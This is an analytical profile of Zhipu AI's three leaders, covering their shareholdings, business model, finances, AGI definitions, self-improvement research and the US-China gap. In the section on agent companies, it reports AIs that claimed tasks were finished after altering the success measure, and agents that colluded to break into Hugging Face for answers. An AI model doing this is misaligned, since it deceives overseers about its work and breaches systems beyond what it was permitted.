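# The leaders of Zhipu AI: Tang Jie, Zhang Peng and Liu Debing

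## Who runs Zhipu, and who holds which power

Zhipu AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code and increasingly carry out whole tasks by themselves. It came out of Tsinghua University's computer science department in 2019 and uses the name Z.ai abroad. Its models are called GLM (General Language Model), and it publishes many of them for anyone to download. Its declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-level ability. In January 2026 it sold shares on the Hong Kong exchange under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised on the listing, says it was the first by a large-model developer anywhere. By August the company had changed its English name to Z.AI Co., Ltd., which appears on the *Notice of Board Meeting* (2026) its chairman signed that month.

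Zhipu's three leaders met in the same Tsinghua laboratory. Caixin's profile *智谱三杰* (roughly "The three heroes of Zhipu", 2026) presents them as chief scientist Tang Jie, chief executive Zhang Peng and chairman Liu Debing. Tang is responsible for technology, Zhang for the business and Liu for capital.

Tang earned his doctorate at Tsinghua in 2006, according to Caixin, and then worked on AMiner, an academic search platform that has served more than 30 million users. He is still a professor at Tsinghua. Zhang joined the laboratory, the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), after completing a master's degree in 2005. The company's filings call him "Dr.", so he must have earned a doctorate later. Liu earned his doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and came to Tsinghua only in 2013, as a senior engineer.

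Sources disagree about who founded Zhipu. Caixin credits Tang, Zhang and Liu, and dates the founding to June 2019. Chinese headlines tend to credit Tang alone, while other accounts pair him with Li Juanzi, a Tsinghua professor from the same laboratory. The market-data site Alpha Spread lists five co-founders: Tang, Zhang, Liu, Li, and Wang Shaolan, a deputy general manager. However, it is a weak guide, since it gives the title of chief scientist to a Zhang Bo and not to Tang. *张鹏：AI大模型正加速迈向具备泛化能力的通用智能* (王, 何 and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhang, at a forum in Changsha in November 2026, credited the department and no individual. The list of people who have since agreed to vote together is definite, and it is more useful than a list of founders.

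### Seats and votes

Tang Jie does not sit on the board. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Notice of Board Meeting* (2026), from March, lists nine directors: three executives (Liu, Zhang Peng and Zhang Xiaohan), three non-executives, including Li Juanzi, and three independents. By July, Xu Wenming had replaced Tang Ying as an independent director, but the company's *Clarification Announcement* (2026) still does not list Tang Jie. Still, a founder's standing at Zhipu does not depend on a directorship. The company's 2025 annual report opens with a "Founder's Statement", where a Hong Kong company would normally put a chairman's statement.

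Power at Zhipu depends partly on shares. The company began preparing for a listing in spring 2025, when it signed an agreement with the investment bank CICC and filed documents with the Chinese securities regulator (Chang and Li, 2025, *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO*). At that point Tang directly owned 7.41% of the company. Liu owned only 0.26%, but he controlled about 17.4% of the votes, more than twice Tang's share, through a shareholding platform. Such a platform is usually a limited partnership in which many people, often staff, own the economic interest and a general partner decides how the shares vote.

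Those two blocks make about 25%, but the allied group held about 37% because Tang and Liu had other partners under an acting-in-concert agreement, a contract in which shareholders keep their own shares but promise to vote together. According to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), the agreement dates from 5 April 2023 and runs for as long as any party holds or controls shares. The parties are Liu, Tang, Li Juanzi, Zhang Peng, Xu Bin and three partnerships. Wang Shaolan is a co-founder but not a party. Because of this agreement, Hong Kong securities law treats each party as having an interest in the others' shares. The company's summary of the agreement contains no rule for settling disagreements among the parties, which would help in comparing Tang's power with Liu's.

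The group did not sell any shares, but its stake has since shrunk because Zhipu issued new ones. The group held 33.03% on the eve of the listing and 29.84% on 9 July 2026, and both figures work out to about 133 million shares. Hong Kong's listing rules treat a holder of 30% or more as a controlling shareholder, and the group fell just below that line in February, when Zhipu issued extra shares to meet demand from the listing. The July placing reduced the group's stake to 28.58%.

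That is still a strong position in a company with scattered owners. Under Chinese company law, changes to the articles of association, mergers and capital increases need two-thirds of the votes present at a shareholders' meeting. The allies hold 28.58% of all shares, so they can block any of these unless turnout exceeds about 86%, but they cannot pass one alone. Three of the nine directors (Liu, Zhang Peng and Li) belong to the group.

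Liu still holds the largest share within the group. etnet's *Company Information* puts his disclosed interest at listing at 91.6 million shares, which is 20.82% of the company and over two-thirds of the allies' combined holding. Very little of that can be his own money, if the 2025 split is any guide. Tang's influence is over research. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) covers the letter in which he announced the "Touch High" plan, Zhipu's research strategy for the next two years, to staff. He can direct the laboratory without a seat on the board because the people who do have seats are old colleagues bound to him by contract, an arrangement that would look much less secure if they fell out.

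### The decisions behind the reputations

Tang's authority rests largely on having been right enough about what to build. Zhipu turned to the current kind of language model only after May 2020, when the US laboratory OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a model that could attempt many tasks from a few written examples. Zhipu went "all-in", according to Caixin, and took part in Wudao 2.0, a Chinese project that produced a model with 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Training models that large cost too much and took too long, so the company fell back on smaller GLM models.

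In late 2021 Zhipu changed course again and went back to models with more than 100 billion parameters, because larger models performed better on tasks they had not been trained on. To afford the attempt, it bought used graphics processors from game developers. The resulting model, GLM-130B, came out in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and made large language models popular.

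In a staff letter of July 2026, reproduced in 36Kr's *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信* (2026), Tang places GLM-130B a full year and a half before ChatGPT took off. That is true only if one counts from the start of the effort in 2021. The substance of his claim still holds, because a small university spin-off committed scarce money to very large models before there was a market for them. Younger researchers around Tang at Tsinghua did much of the work. Du Zhengxiao was first author of the paper that introduced GLM, and Zeng Aohan of the one on GLM-130B.

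In early 2025, Zhipu moved its resources into coding and reasoning. The prompt was a Chinese rival, DeepSeek, which had released for free R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Tang thought the contest to build a better chatbot was more or less over. Sina's *智谱创始人唐杰谈DeepSeek* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he called DeepSeek's arrival a shock that almost nobody in research or industry had expected, and said it opened a new paradigm in which AI does things.

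In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), Zhipu gives a technical reason for its focus on coding. A program runs or fails and its tests pass or don't, so training has a clear signal that essays and conversations don't provide. The company expects the skills a model learns on long programming jobs (planning, using tools, recovering from errors) to carry over to other work, and offers its cybersecurity results as the first sign that they do.

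The bet succeeded. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, ranked second in the world on Code Arena's list for front-end web development, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and investors began calling Zhipu "China's Anthropic". Tang's share of the credit is harder to establish, because he is the one who explains the decision in public, but Caixin describes it as the outcome of internal discussions.

It also coincided with departures. By July 2025 Zhang Fan, once chief operating officer, had left and started his own company, and a colleague who ran Zhipu's smart-device business was reportedly about to join him. That autumn, Zhipu was reported to have broken up a product centre of about 60 people and moved some of them elsewhere. DoNews' *智谱AI*, an index of headlines, lists both items and attributes the second to internal restructuring. The breakup would fit a company that was narrowing to models and code,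 though nobody at Zhipu seems to have described it that way.

### Zhang's business

Zhang had to turn this into revenue. For years Zhipu earned most of its money from on-premises work, in which it installed a model on a customer's own machines, adapted it, and collected a fee on delivery. The alternative is Model as a Service (MaaS), in which customers use a model over the internet while it stays on computers that Zhipu runs. They pay by subscription or by the token, a word fragment used to measure text.

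The case for MaaS (model as a service) is that it removes the setup work for each customer, turns one-off projects into recurring income, and lets a better model reach every customer at once. Management sums this up in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* as "AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale". Neither factor has a unit, so this is a slogan rather than a usable equation. But it implies that customers will use a more capable model more and also pay more for it, which can be checked.

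In early 2026, Zhipu raised the price of API calls (requests that a customer's software sends to the model) by 83% and still could not meet demand. It also raised the price of its coding subscription, which had attracted over 242,000 paying developers, by 30%. In March, annualised API revenue was RMB1.7 billion, 60 times what it had been a year earlier. Annualised figures can mislead because they extrapolate from a short period, but the half-year accounts support this one, with actual API revenue of RMB825 million for January to June.

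| Period | Revenue (RMB m) | Share from open platform and API | Gross margin | Loss (RMB m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 312.4 | 15.5% | 56.3% | 2,958 |
| 2025 | 724.3 | 26.3% | 41.0% | 4,718 |
| First half of 2026 | 953.9 | 86.5% | 26.4% | 2,072 |

In the first half of 2026, Zhipu took in more than in the whole of 2025, and MaaS went from a sideline to nearly the entire business. Running models for customers costs far more than handing over software, so Zhipu's gross margin (fourth column) has more than halved since 2024. The MaaS margin itself rose from 3.3% in 2024 to 18.9% in 2025, and was about 23% in the first half of 2026 if the rest of the business kept its 2025 margin. Management says that it cut the cost of producing a token by 80% over those six months, largely on Chinese-made chips, which are especially important to Zhipu because it is on the US Entity List of restricted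 buyers.

The loss narrowed from RMB2,358 million in the first half of 2025, but that earlier figure included RMB429 million of accounting charges on investors' redemption rights, which ended with the listing. On the company's adjusted measure, the loss grew by 12.1%. Research and development alone cost RMB2,131 million, over twice the revenue.

Pricing power may also be short-lived. Mo and Baptista, reporting for Reuters on the half-year results, point to price cuts by rivals such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot, and to revenues that remain a fraction of those at the US laboratories. Zhipu is cutting prices too. In August it released GLM-5.3-Flash, which it says outperforms GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price. That helps the second factor in the formula but casts doubt on the idea that the first factor lets a company charge more.

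### Liu's capital

Liu's part is to keep raising the money that this spending requires. He says very little in public. At the January listing he thanked the Hong Kong government and Cyberport, the technology park whose companies include Zhipu, in a statement published in Cyberport's *數碼港企業智譜港交所上市成「全球大模型第一股」市值破 528 億* (2026). Speeches or interviews in which he sets out his own views are hard to find even in Chinese, so his work has to be judged by the deals.

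Zhipu sold 37.4 million shares in the listing at HK$116.20 each, raising about HK$4.35 billion and valuing the company at HK$51.8 billion, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Including the extra shares issued in February, Zhipu netted HK$4.9 billion. By the end of June it had spent over 93% of that.

By then the shares had risen more than twentyfold. They reached HK$2,980 on 22 June, valuing the company at more than HK$1.3 trillion. Early investors became free to sell on 8 July, and the next morning Zhipu signed an agreement to place up to 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588, 13% below the last close. Taibo's *Zhipu completes HKD 31.4 billion placement for Tang Jie* (2026) reports that the placing closed in full on 13 July and raised HK$31.4 billion. That was about six times as much as Zhipu raised in its listing, from fewer than half as many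 shares.

The placing was timed very well for the company but poorly for the buyers. On 9 October the shares closed at HK$641.50, according to Google Finance's *Z.AI Co Ltd* page, which is 60% below the placing price but still five and a half times what investors paid in January. Sina's *智谱AI创始人唐杰:我们不看公司市值,大模型时代估值体系发生变化* (2026) reports that Tang told a conference of listed companies in May that he does not watch the market value and would rather see AGI achieved. He can perhaps ignore it because Liu evidently follows it.

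In September, TMTPost's *50亿美元融资背后，智谱在赌一个怎样的未来？* reported a further financing of US$5 billion. Liu is also pursuing a second listing, on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies, where Zhipu hopes to raise RMB15 billion, according to Bamboo Works' *Knowledge Atlas*. Shareholders approved the plan on 22 June 2026. In July, when some media reported that the company had withdrawn, Liu signed a denial blaming "malicious market speculation" and noting that Zhipu had already completed its tutoring, the supervised preparation that mainland regulators require before a company applies. The plan allows for up to 38.8 million new shares, according to DoNews' *智谱*. If Zhipu issued all of them on top of the July placing and the allies bought none, the allies' share of the votes would fall to about 26%.

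## What Tang and Zhang mean by AGI, and how they plan to reach it

Tang and Zhang both say Zhipu exists to build AGI, but they define it differently. Tang defined it in a letter to staff on 11 July 2026, which 36Kr published in full. He writes that AGI is the sum of all humanity's wisdom, not that of any one genius. It should be able to create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity, which he calls the only criterion for having reached the summit.

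Zhang sets a lower bar for AGI. Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* translates his conversation with Fang Sanwen, founder of the Chinese investment site Xueqiu. The conversation must date from 2026, because Zhang says a wave of foreign users joined a Chinese social platform "last year", and that happened in January 2025. He says that AGI has no authoritative definition, and that people can probably achieve it if they define it sensibly. He describes a behavioural definition in the spirit of Alan Turing, who proposed judging a machine's intelligence by its conversation. Under this definition, a system counts as AGI once it reaches the average human level across a range of abilities.

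Zhang calls this "one view" and says Zhipu has its own definition. The closest he comes to giving it is a five-level scale of progress towards AGI. L1 is learning and compressing knowledge, L2 is reasoning, L3 is self-learning, L4 is rudimentary consciousness and L5 is full consciousness. He puts current models around the middle of L3.

Tang doesn't keep to his own definition. Later in the letter he cites a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*, for the idea that superintelligence could come from running many AGIs at once. If the number running grows tenfold a year, it reaches 100 million in five years, and together they amount to a superintelligence even if no single model exceeds human level. This argument assumes that an AGI is roughly as capable as one person, which is close to Zhang's definition, rather than that it holds the sum of human wisdom, as Tang's definition requires.

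### Whether a proof would count

By late 2026, AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics. Their proofs are original knowledge in any ordinary sense, but whether they are on the level of relativity depends on what one thinks Einstein achieved. Whoever poses a conjecture has already said what would settle it, and a computer can check the proof. Einstein had no such target when he developed general relativity. Much of the mathematics he needed already existed, and his new idea was that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Astronomers found strong evidence for it only in 1919, four years after he published it.

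Tang chose a physical theory as his example, not a theorem, so the stricter reading seems the natural one. On that reading, a proof doesn't pass, however hard the problem was. A proof that introduced concepts that other fields then adopted would come closer. But Tang gives no procedure for deciding, so somebody would have to judge how great a discovery was, and scientists can take years to agree.

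字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), a commentary on the letter, includes a version of the test that people could run. It quotes a question from the DeepMind report about whether an AI with all the information of Einstein's time could derive general relativity by itself. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that today's systems could not. He said this before the latest proofs, but they don't answer the question, because solving a stated problem is a different task from deriving a new theory.

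A system could easily pass one leader's test for AGI and fail the other's. A machine could match the average person at everything and still fail Tang's test, because almost nobody has produced anything like relativity. A machine could also discover new physics and still fail Zhang's, because it was worse than most people at ordinary things. Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a small example of such uneven ability in January 2026, in a discussion translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). He said that models could make out finer detail in a picture than people can, but had trouble telling left from right.

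Zhang's definition also lacks a list of abilities, and whether current models meet it depends on which abilities are included. They arguably surpass the average person already in knowledge, mathematics and code, but they do not in physical work or in learning a job over several months.

### Why consciousness is on the scale

The top of Zhang's scale fits badly with a behavioural definition of AGI. Observers can check knowledge, reasoning and self-learning by watching what a system does, but they have no agreed way to check for consciousness, and average human performance doesn't obviously require it. On the definition Zhang gave Fang, AGI could arrive at L3, so L4 and L5 would measure something else. He includes them because he sees self-awareness as the real difference between people and machines. He says people know that "I am me" and AI obviously doesn't yet, but he offers no test for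 self-awareness.

Part of the explanation may be an older habit of speech in the laboratory. Tang's slides *Super intelligence* describe a plan, begun in 2019, for "cognitive" models with "unconscious" exploration and "conscious" decision-making. He pairs these with System 1 and System 2, psychologists' names for fast intuition and slow deliberation. Consciousness in this sense is a way of processing information, and models that reason before answering already have a good deal of it.

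Tang gave self-awareness another practical meaning in his January talk, also in ChinaTalk. He said a self-aware model could explain why it produced something, what it is and what its goals are. Researchers could test for those abilities, although a model might learn to give the right answers without being aware of anything. Tang said he was "somewhat supportive" of the idea that models can become self-aware, and that AI might one day be conscious too.

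By July Tang was less tentative. He writes that once AI has overcome the remaining obstacles to AGI, it will begin to learn what "I" means, then touch on human emotion, and later reach consciousness. So Tang expects consciousness after AGI, on the way to superintelligence, while Zhang sees it as a step towards AGI. Neither gives much of an argument for why consciousness should appear at all.

### Long tasks and the memory problem

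Tang names three "peaks" between current models and AGI. The nearest is the long-horizon task, work that a model plans and carries out over weeks, months or even years. In a post in May, which 字母榜 summarises, he called this the area most likely to see a breakthrough in 2026. Tang wants a model that takes a goal, breaks it into steps, uses tools, tries things out and returns a result, whereas today's models are like an adviser who answers one question at a time.

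His example is the search for security flaws in software. A human hacker reads the code, sets up a test environment, tries different attacks, discards false alarms and confirms what is left. A model that has learned this routine doesn't need to be more skilled than the best hackers, because thousands of copies can run day and night.

This example is favourable because an attack either works or doesn't. Many long tasks give no such signal. In a November speech in Changsha, reported by 王 and colleagues, Zhang said that such tasks may have no standard answer.

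Errors also accumulate. If a job has 1,000 steps that must all succeed, and the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, its chance of finishing is about 37% (0.999^1,000). In the July letter, Tang wants a model to split a goal such as designing a new type of anti-cancer molecule into thousands of subtasks. To get through that many, a model must notice its own mistakes and remember what it learned from them, which is presumably why his May post listed continual learning and self-judgement as further requirements.

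In January, Tang said that models' memory and continual learning were insufficient and that self-awareness was a very difficult problem, though models could already reflect on their work to some extent. Six months later, he wrote that memory, continual learning and self-judgement, which people had thought would require a new paradigm, were gradually ceasing to be problems. He argued that long context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and retrieval-augmented generation (looking up relevant documents and adding them to the model's input) were approaching an early form of memory. He also argued that frequent model releases were approaching continual learning, and that the most advanced models already showed the beginnings of self-judgement.

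The part about memory is half right. Zhipu's page for *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* advertises a context of one million tokens that holds up over long jobs. Qu Ao, a researcher formerly at ByteDance, says in 凤凰网's *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026) that agents (models that act through tools) can now keep track of where they are in a task, and that this has made long tasks feasible. For a programming job of a few days, good notes may be all the memory a model needs. But neither method changes the model's parameters, so it starts the next job with more to read and no more skill. Lin made a similar complaint about his own team's efforts, saying that the memory contained what he had done before but was only recalling past events.

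The claim about releases is weaker. Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June, and was using GLM-5.3 by September. These releases came quickly, but the learning happens at the company, where people choose new data and train again. An engineer who finds a quirk in a customer's database can use that knowledge the next day, whereas a model could benefit only after the next release, months later, and only if Zhipu had collected the relevant data.

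In January, Tang himself said that retraining a foundation model and then repeating the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) gave poor returns for the effort, and that he was sure a more efficient paradigm would emerge in 2026. By July, retraining more often had become part of his answer, but he doesn't seem to think the problem is solved. His plan includes a new memory architecture, and in a September lecture at Tsinghua, reported in 快科技's *智谱AI创始人唐杰在清华开讲AI前沿课* (2026), he still described getting models to remember and evolve by themselves as work for 2026.

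### Companies made of agents

The next peak is a system of agents that runs itself. According to 字母榜, one agent would plan while others would do research, write code, test it and look for flaws. On very large jobs, another agent would allocate computing power and check the rest. Tang used to talk about the one-person company, in which one human directs many AIs. In the letter, he says he expects fully automated companies and wants to build societies of thousands of agents with different skills and "personalities" that debate and review one another's code.

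He gives less evidence here than for the other peaks, and relies mainly on the claim that memory, continual learning and self-judgement are becoming feasible. Self-judgement is the weakest part of this claim, because several copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so a second agent's approval may add little.

Agents can also cheat. In 澎湃新闻's *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* (2026), Ma Xingjun, a researcher at Fudan University, says that in his work on self-improving systems, an AI would sometimes report that it had finished a task when it had actually changed the measure of success. The same article recounts an OpenAI case in which several agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a problem. Adding agents doesn't help if they agree to cheat, so such a system needs a check that the agents can't alter. Tang's letter doesn't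 describe one.

### Models that train models

Tang calls self-training the hardest and most tempting peak. He writes that models already write code, clean and synthesise data, and help to train other models, which uses computing power but saves people's time. He wants to go much further, with factories for synthetic data, "self-play" in which AIs learn by competing with each other, and systems that can rewrite their own code inside a secure sandbox. His aim is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which better AI does better AI research, which produces better AI. Li (2026) reported on 2 November, in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, that Tang called this a critical pathway to AGI, while warning of new risks for human oversight.

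Tang's best evidence came in September. According to 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026), an agent running on GLM-5.3 built and tuned the system that serves a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. In under two weeks, the agent tripled the system's throughput, the amount of text it can process in a given time.

凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) describes how Zhipu's engineers built quick checks that the agent could run for itself. The checks covered whether a calculation was correct, where the time was going and which option was faster under which conditions. Without them, an agent that learns only that throughput has fallen by 20% can't tell where the fault is or what to measure next, and a full test takes hours. In one case the agent traced a delay in data transfers to a software lock that the program never released. The repair cut the overhead from more than 30%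 to under 1%.

This is impressive engineering, but it made a model cheaper to run, not more intelligent. Much of the gain was also catching up from a low starting point. Tang said the chips' software was immature, with missing components and documentation that often left the team guessing, and the work brought cost per token roughly level with mainstream Nvidia hardware.

Faster serving could still feed back into training, because it lets a model make more practice attempts on the same chips. Yicai's *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (2026) reports Tang's view that every task an agent completes can become a training ground for its successors.

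Tang said that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop" now existed. *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a column in the Economic Observer, gives a useful standard for full recursive self-improvement, in which a system finds its own shortcomings, proposes changes, makes them, undergoes independent evaluation and needs people less with each round. Zhipu's agent found shortcomings, proposed changes and made them, but people still set the goals, built the feedback and reviewed every high-risk change.

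Tang's method is hard to extend to work that nobody can check quickly. Self-play works in Go because the rules determine who won. No such rules can settle whether a new theory of physics is right, and experiments can take years. The method is therefore strongest on problems with fast, objective feedback, but Tang's own test of AGI requires a discovery that can't be checked this way.

In October he seemed to allow for this. 东方财富网's *智谱唐杰：以前AI从数据中学习，现在AI要向人类学习* (2026) reports him telling a conference that AI now has to learn from humans how to solve complex problems. This is hard to reconcile with "fully" self-training, unless he means that models should first learn how experts work and then practise without them.

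### Two years of reaching higher

Tang had outlined this strategy in a letter to staff on 8 January, the day Zhipu listed, which TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Targets Global Leadership in 2026* (2026) summarises. He promised GLM-5 soon, through further scaling and new technology. He also wrote that the Transformer, the design behind most large language models, was showing its limits in long contexts, memory and updating, and he set up a unit called X-Lab to look for new designs. In July he described the listing as the start of a full return to foundation-model research.

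Zhipu scaled up quickly. It released GLM-5 on 11 February with 744 billion parameters, about twice as many as GLM-4.5, and increased the training data from 23 trillion to 28.5 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026).

Progress on new designs is harder to see from outside. One fault the agent repaired in September was in a component called KDA, which appears to be the Delta Attention that Zhipu's rival Moonshot developed to handle long contexts more efficiently. If so, Zhipu has started to move beyond the standard Transformer, at least partly by using Moonshot's idea.

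The Touch High plan commits the company to this course for two years. Its three capability goals match the three peaks, and a fourth goal concerns safety. Jiang (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*, quotes Tang as saying that Zhipu "would not pursue short-term monetisation from AI applications". This gives up less than it seems to, because Zhipu makes most of its money from access to its models, which Tang didn't propose to give up.

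Zhang seems to give customers a larger role in research than Tang does. He told Fang that a company can no longer perfect the algorithm first and think about delivery later, because the path from research to product has become so short. Zhipu does its research while shipping products, so that users can say what needs fixing. But Zhang agrees with Tang on the priority, and said that research spending is mainly meant to keep the lead in models, since all the commercial work depends on it.

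Zhipu's history supports Zhang on that point. Tang said in January that after GLM-4.5 came out, users complained that it couldn't program a game like *Plants vs. Zombies*. His team found that real programming environments raised many problems it hadn't dealt with, collected a large number of them, and used them for reinforcement learning. A laboratory that had waited for a finished algorithm would have discovered these problems much later. Zhang, however, recalls a large Chinese platform that pushed its model team too hard to commercialise, failed and replaced the team, which gives some support to Tang's view.

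In public the two now describe the same programme. In Changsha on 9 November, Zhang listed four tasks on the way to AGI: long-horizon tasks, autonomous agent systems, full self-training and safety governance. These are Tang's four goals, in the same order, and 王 and colleagues quote phrases almost unchanged from the July letter, such as moving to "digital employees" and turning computing power into the fuel of evolution. But Zhang described general intelligence as the ability to generalise beyond remembered knowledge, which is much closer to what he told Fang than to Tang's demand for another theory of relativity.

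## How far behind the US laboratories they say they are

Zhipu's leaders describe the gap with the US differently depending on what they are measuring. They may mean the time a Chinese laboratory needs to match a particular US model, or how much better the best US model is than the best Chinese one at a given time. They may also mean a difference in research capacity, meaning the chips, people and spare time a laboratory has for untried ideas.

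Distance and lag can move in opposite directions. Suppose US models gain one point a month on some test and Chinese models follow six months behind, so they trail by six points. If the US pace then triples and the lag falls to four months, they trail by 12. Tang's most pessimistic remark, from January 2026, was about distance, and his boldest, from June, was about lag. Zhang is more inclined to ask whether the two countries are competing for the same thing.

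### Tang's warning in January

On 10 January, two days after Zhipu's listing, Tang spoke at AGI-Next, a summit that Zhipu and Tsinghua held in Beijing. In ChinaTalk's translation, he thought it more likely that "our gap might still be widening" than that China's latest open models had overtaken America's, as people might think. US laboratories keep most of their models closed, so Chinese developers lead in open models without facing their strongest competitors. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports that other speakers at the summit thought the gap was wide and could grow.

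Events that spring supported his point about closed models. According to Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk* (2026), the US laboratory Anthropic previewed a model called Mythos 5 to selected organisations in early April. The public got only a weakened version, Fable 5, in June. Anyone comparing public models in those two months would have underestimated Anthropic. Chinese models could become equally hard to judge if Beijing restricts overseas access to the best of them, which regulators were considering in July.

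Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba, was the bluntest speaker on research capacity. He said the US might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China, and that OpenAI and others devote a huge amount of theirs to next-generation research, while his own side used most of its computing power just to meet delivery commitments. Zhipu presumably has the same problem, since it couldn't meet demand for its API in early 2026. When the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, Lin said 20% and called that very optimistic.

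Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thought the chance was quite high, but he said that China needed its own advanced lithography (the machines that print chips) and more people willing to take risks. In his experience, once somebody shows that something can be done, Chinese teams work out how within months. They are much less keen on problems such as long-term memory, where nobody knows whether a solution exists. If he is right, Chinese laboratories should be good at catching up but bad at taking the lead.

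Tang agreed that there was a gap in research, especially in company laboratories, but gave three reasons for hope. He said researchers born in the 1990s and 2000s dare to take big risks. He also said conditions in China are improving, and that the government could help by giving these researchers more time for real innovation. Finally, he said those who stubbornly persist may be the ones who make it to the end.

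None of this answers Lin's point about computing power. Tang came closest when he said that Chinese industry once had ten thousand graphics processors for every one in a university, and that the ratio might now be only ten to one. That would let many more people in China try new ideas, but it wouldn't do much to narrow the gap in computing power between China and the US.

### "Won't take that long"

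Five months later Tang sounded far more confident. On 18 June, just after Zhipu released GLM-5.2, Elon Musk responded to a post on X about when China could produce a rival to Fable 5. Musk guessed the first quarter of 2027. Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

This is consistent with the January warning, because Fable 5 is a fixed target. A Chinese laboratory could match it by December and still be further behind whatever Anthropic had by then. Tang was also addressing different audiences. In January he was telling Chinese researchers not to fool themselves, and in June he was answering an American competitor a few days after a successful launch.

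People have read the reply in different ways. Shen, in *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic’s Fable 5?*, takes it as a forecast that some Chinese model could match Fable 5 before the end of 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* also takes it as a forecast about China, but with the harder target of matching Mythos. Udinmwen (2026), in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*, treats it as a promise about GLM. Musk was responding to a question about China and Fable 5, so a match by any Chinese laboratory should count.

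The match also has to be broad. Udinmwen reports that GLM-5.2 had already beaten Fable 5 on a web design leaderboard by late June. Nobody took that to settle the question. The most useful evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Its "Intelligence Index" combines nine tests. In October the firm replaced version 4 of the index with a harder version 5, and scores on the two are not comparable.

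| Model | Laboratory | Version 4 | Version 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 (June) | Anthropic | about 60 | |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | Anthropic | 66 | |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | | 58 |
| Fable 5.2 (November) | Anthropic | | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Zhipu | 51 | |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Zhipu | 60 | 32 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Moonshot | 57 | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Moonshot | | 46 |

The figure for Fable 5 is inferred from *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026), which puts Kimi K3 three points behind it. Fable 5.2 came out after the index changed versions, so its score of 65 is presumably from version 5 of the index.

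GLM-5.3 drew roughly level with Fable 5 on version 4, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*. The comparison is inexact because Artificial Analysis also made smaller revisions to version 4. Zhipu itself claimed less. In August, Bloomberg's *Z.ai to Rival Anthropic, OpenAI in Coding With New AI Model* (2026) reported that the company said better coding would help GLM-5.3 close the gap with models such as Fable 5.

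The tie looks flattering under version 5 of the index, on which Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GLM-5.3 at 32, below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, at 36. The new tests also widened the best US model's lead over the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. One reason may be that 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers, which developers can't train on. Another is that it covers work where Chinese models are weak, such as doing scientific research on a computer.

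Zhipu looks worse on the new tests even in coding, its speciality. One of them, FrontierCode 2.0, measures whether the people who maintain a piece of software would accept a model's change to it. Opus 5.5 scored 46%. The best open-weight model, from DeepSeek, scored 28%, so GLM-5.3 scored no higher than that.

Moonshot has a stronger case. Analysts at SemiAnalysis already thought in August that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic a lot of money (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*). They also warned against judging all models by a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the time when it was made.

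Artificial Analysis now has a separate Progress Index for comparing models released at different times. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail earlier frontier scores, and puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) links these figures to the Progress Index and adds that Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, reached Fable 5's level after 177 days.

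Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Counting the 93 days back from then, or from Raschka's post on 3 December, gives a date well after Fable 5's launch in June. The frontier score that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached should therefore be at least as high as Fable 5's. On the measure best suited to the question, Tang was right with about two months to spare, but the model came from Moonshot, not Zhipu.

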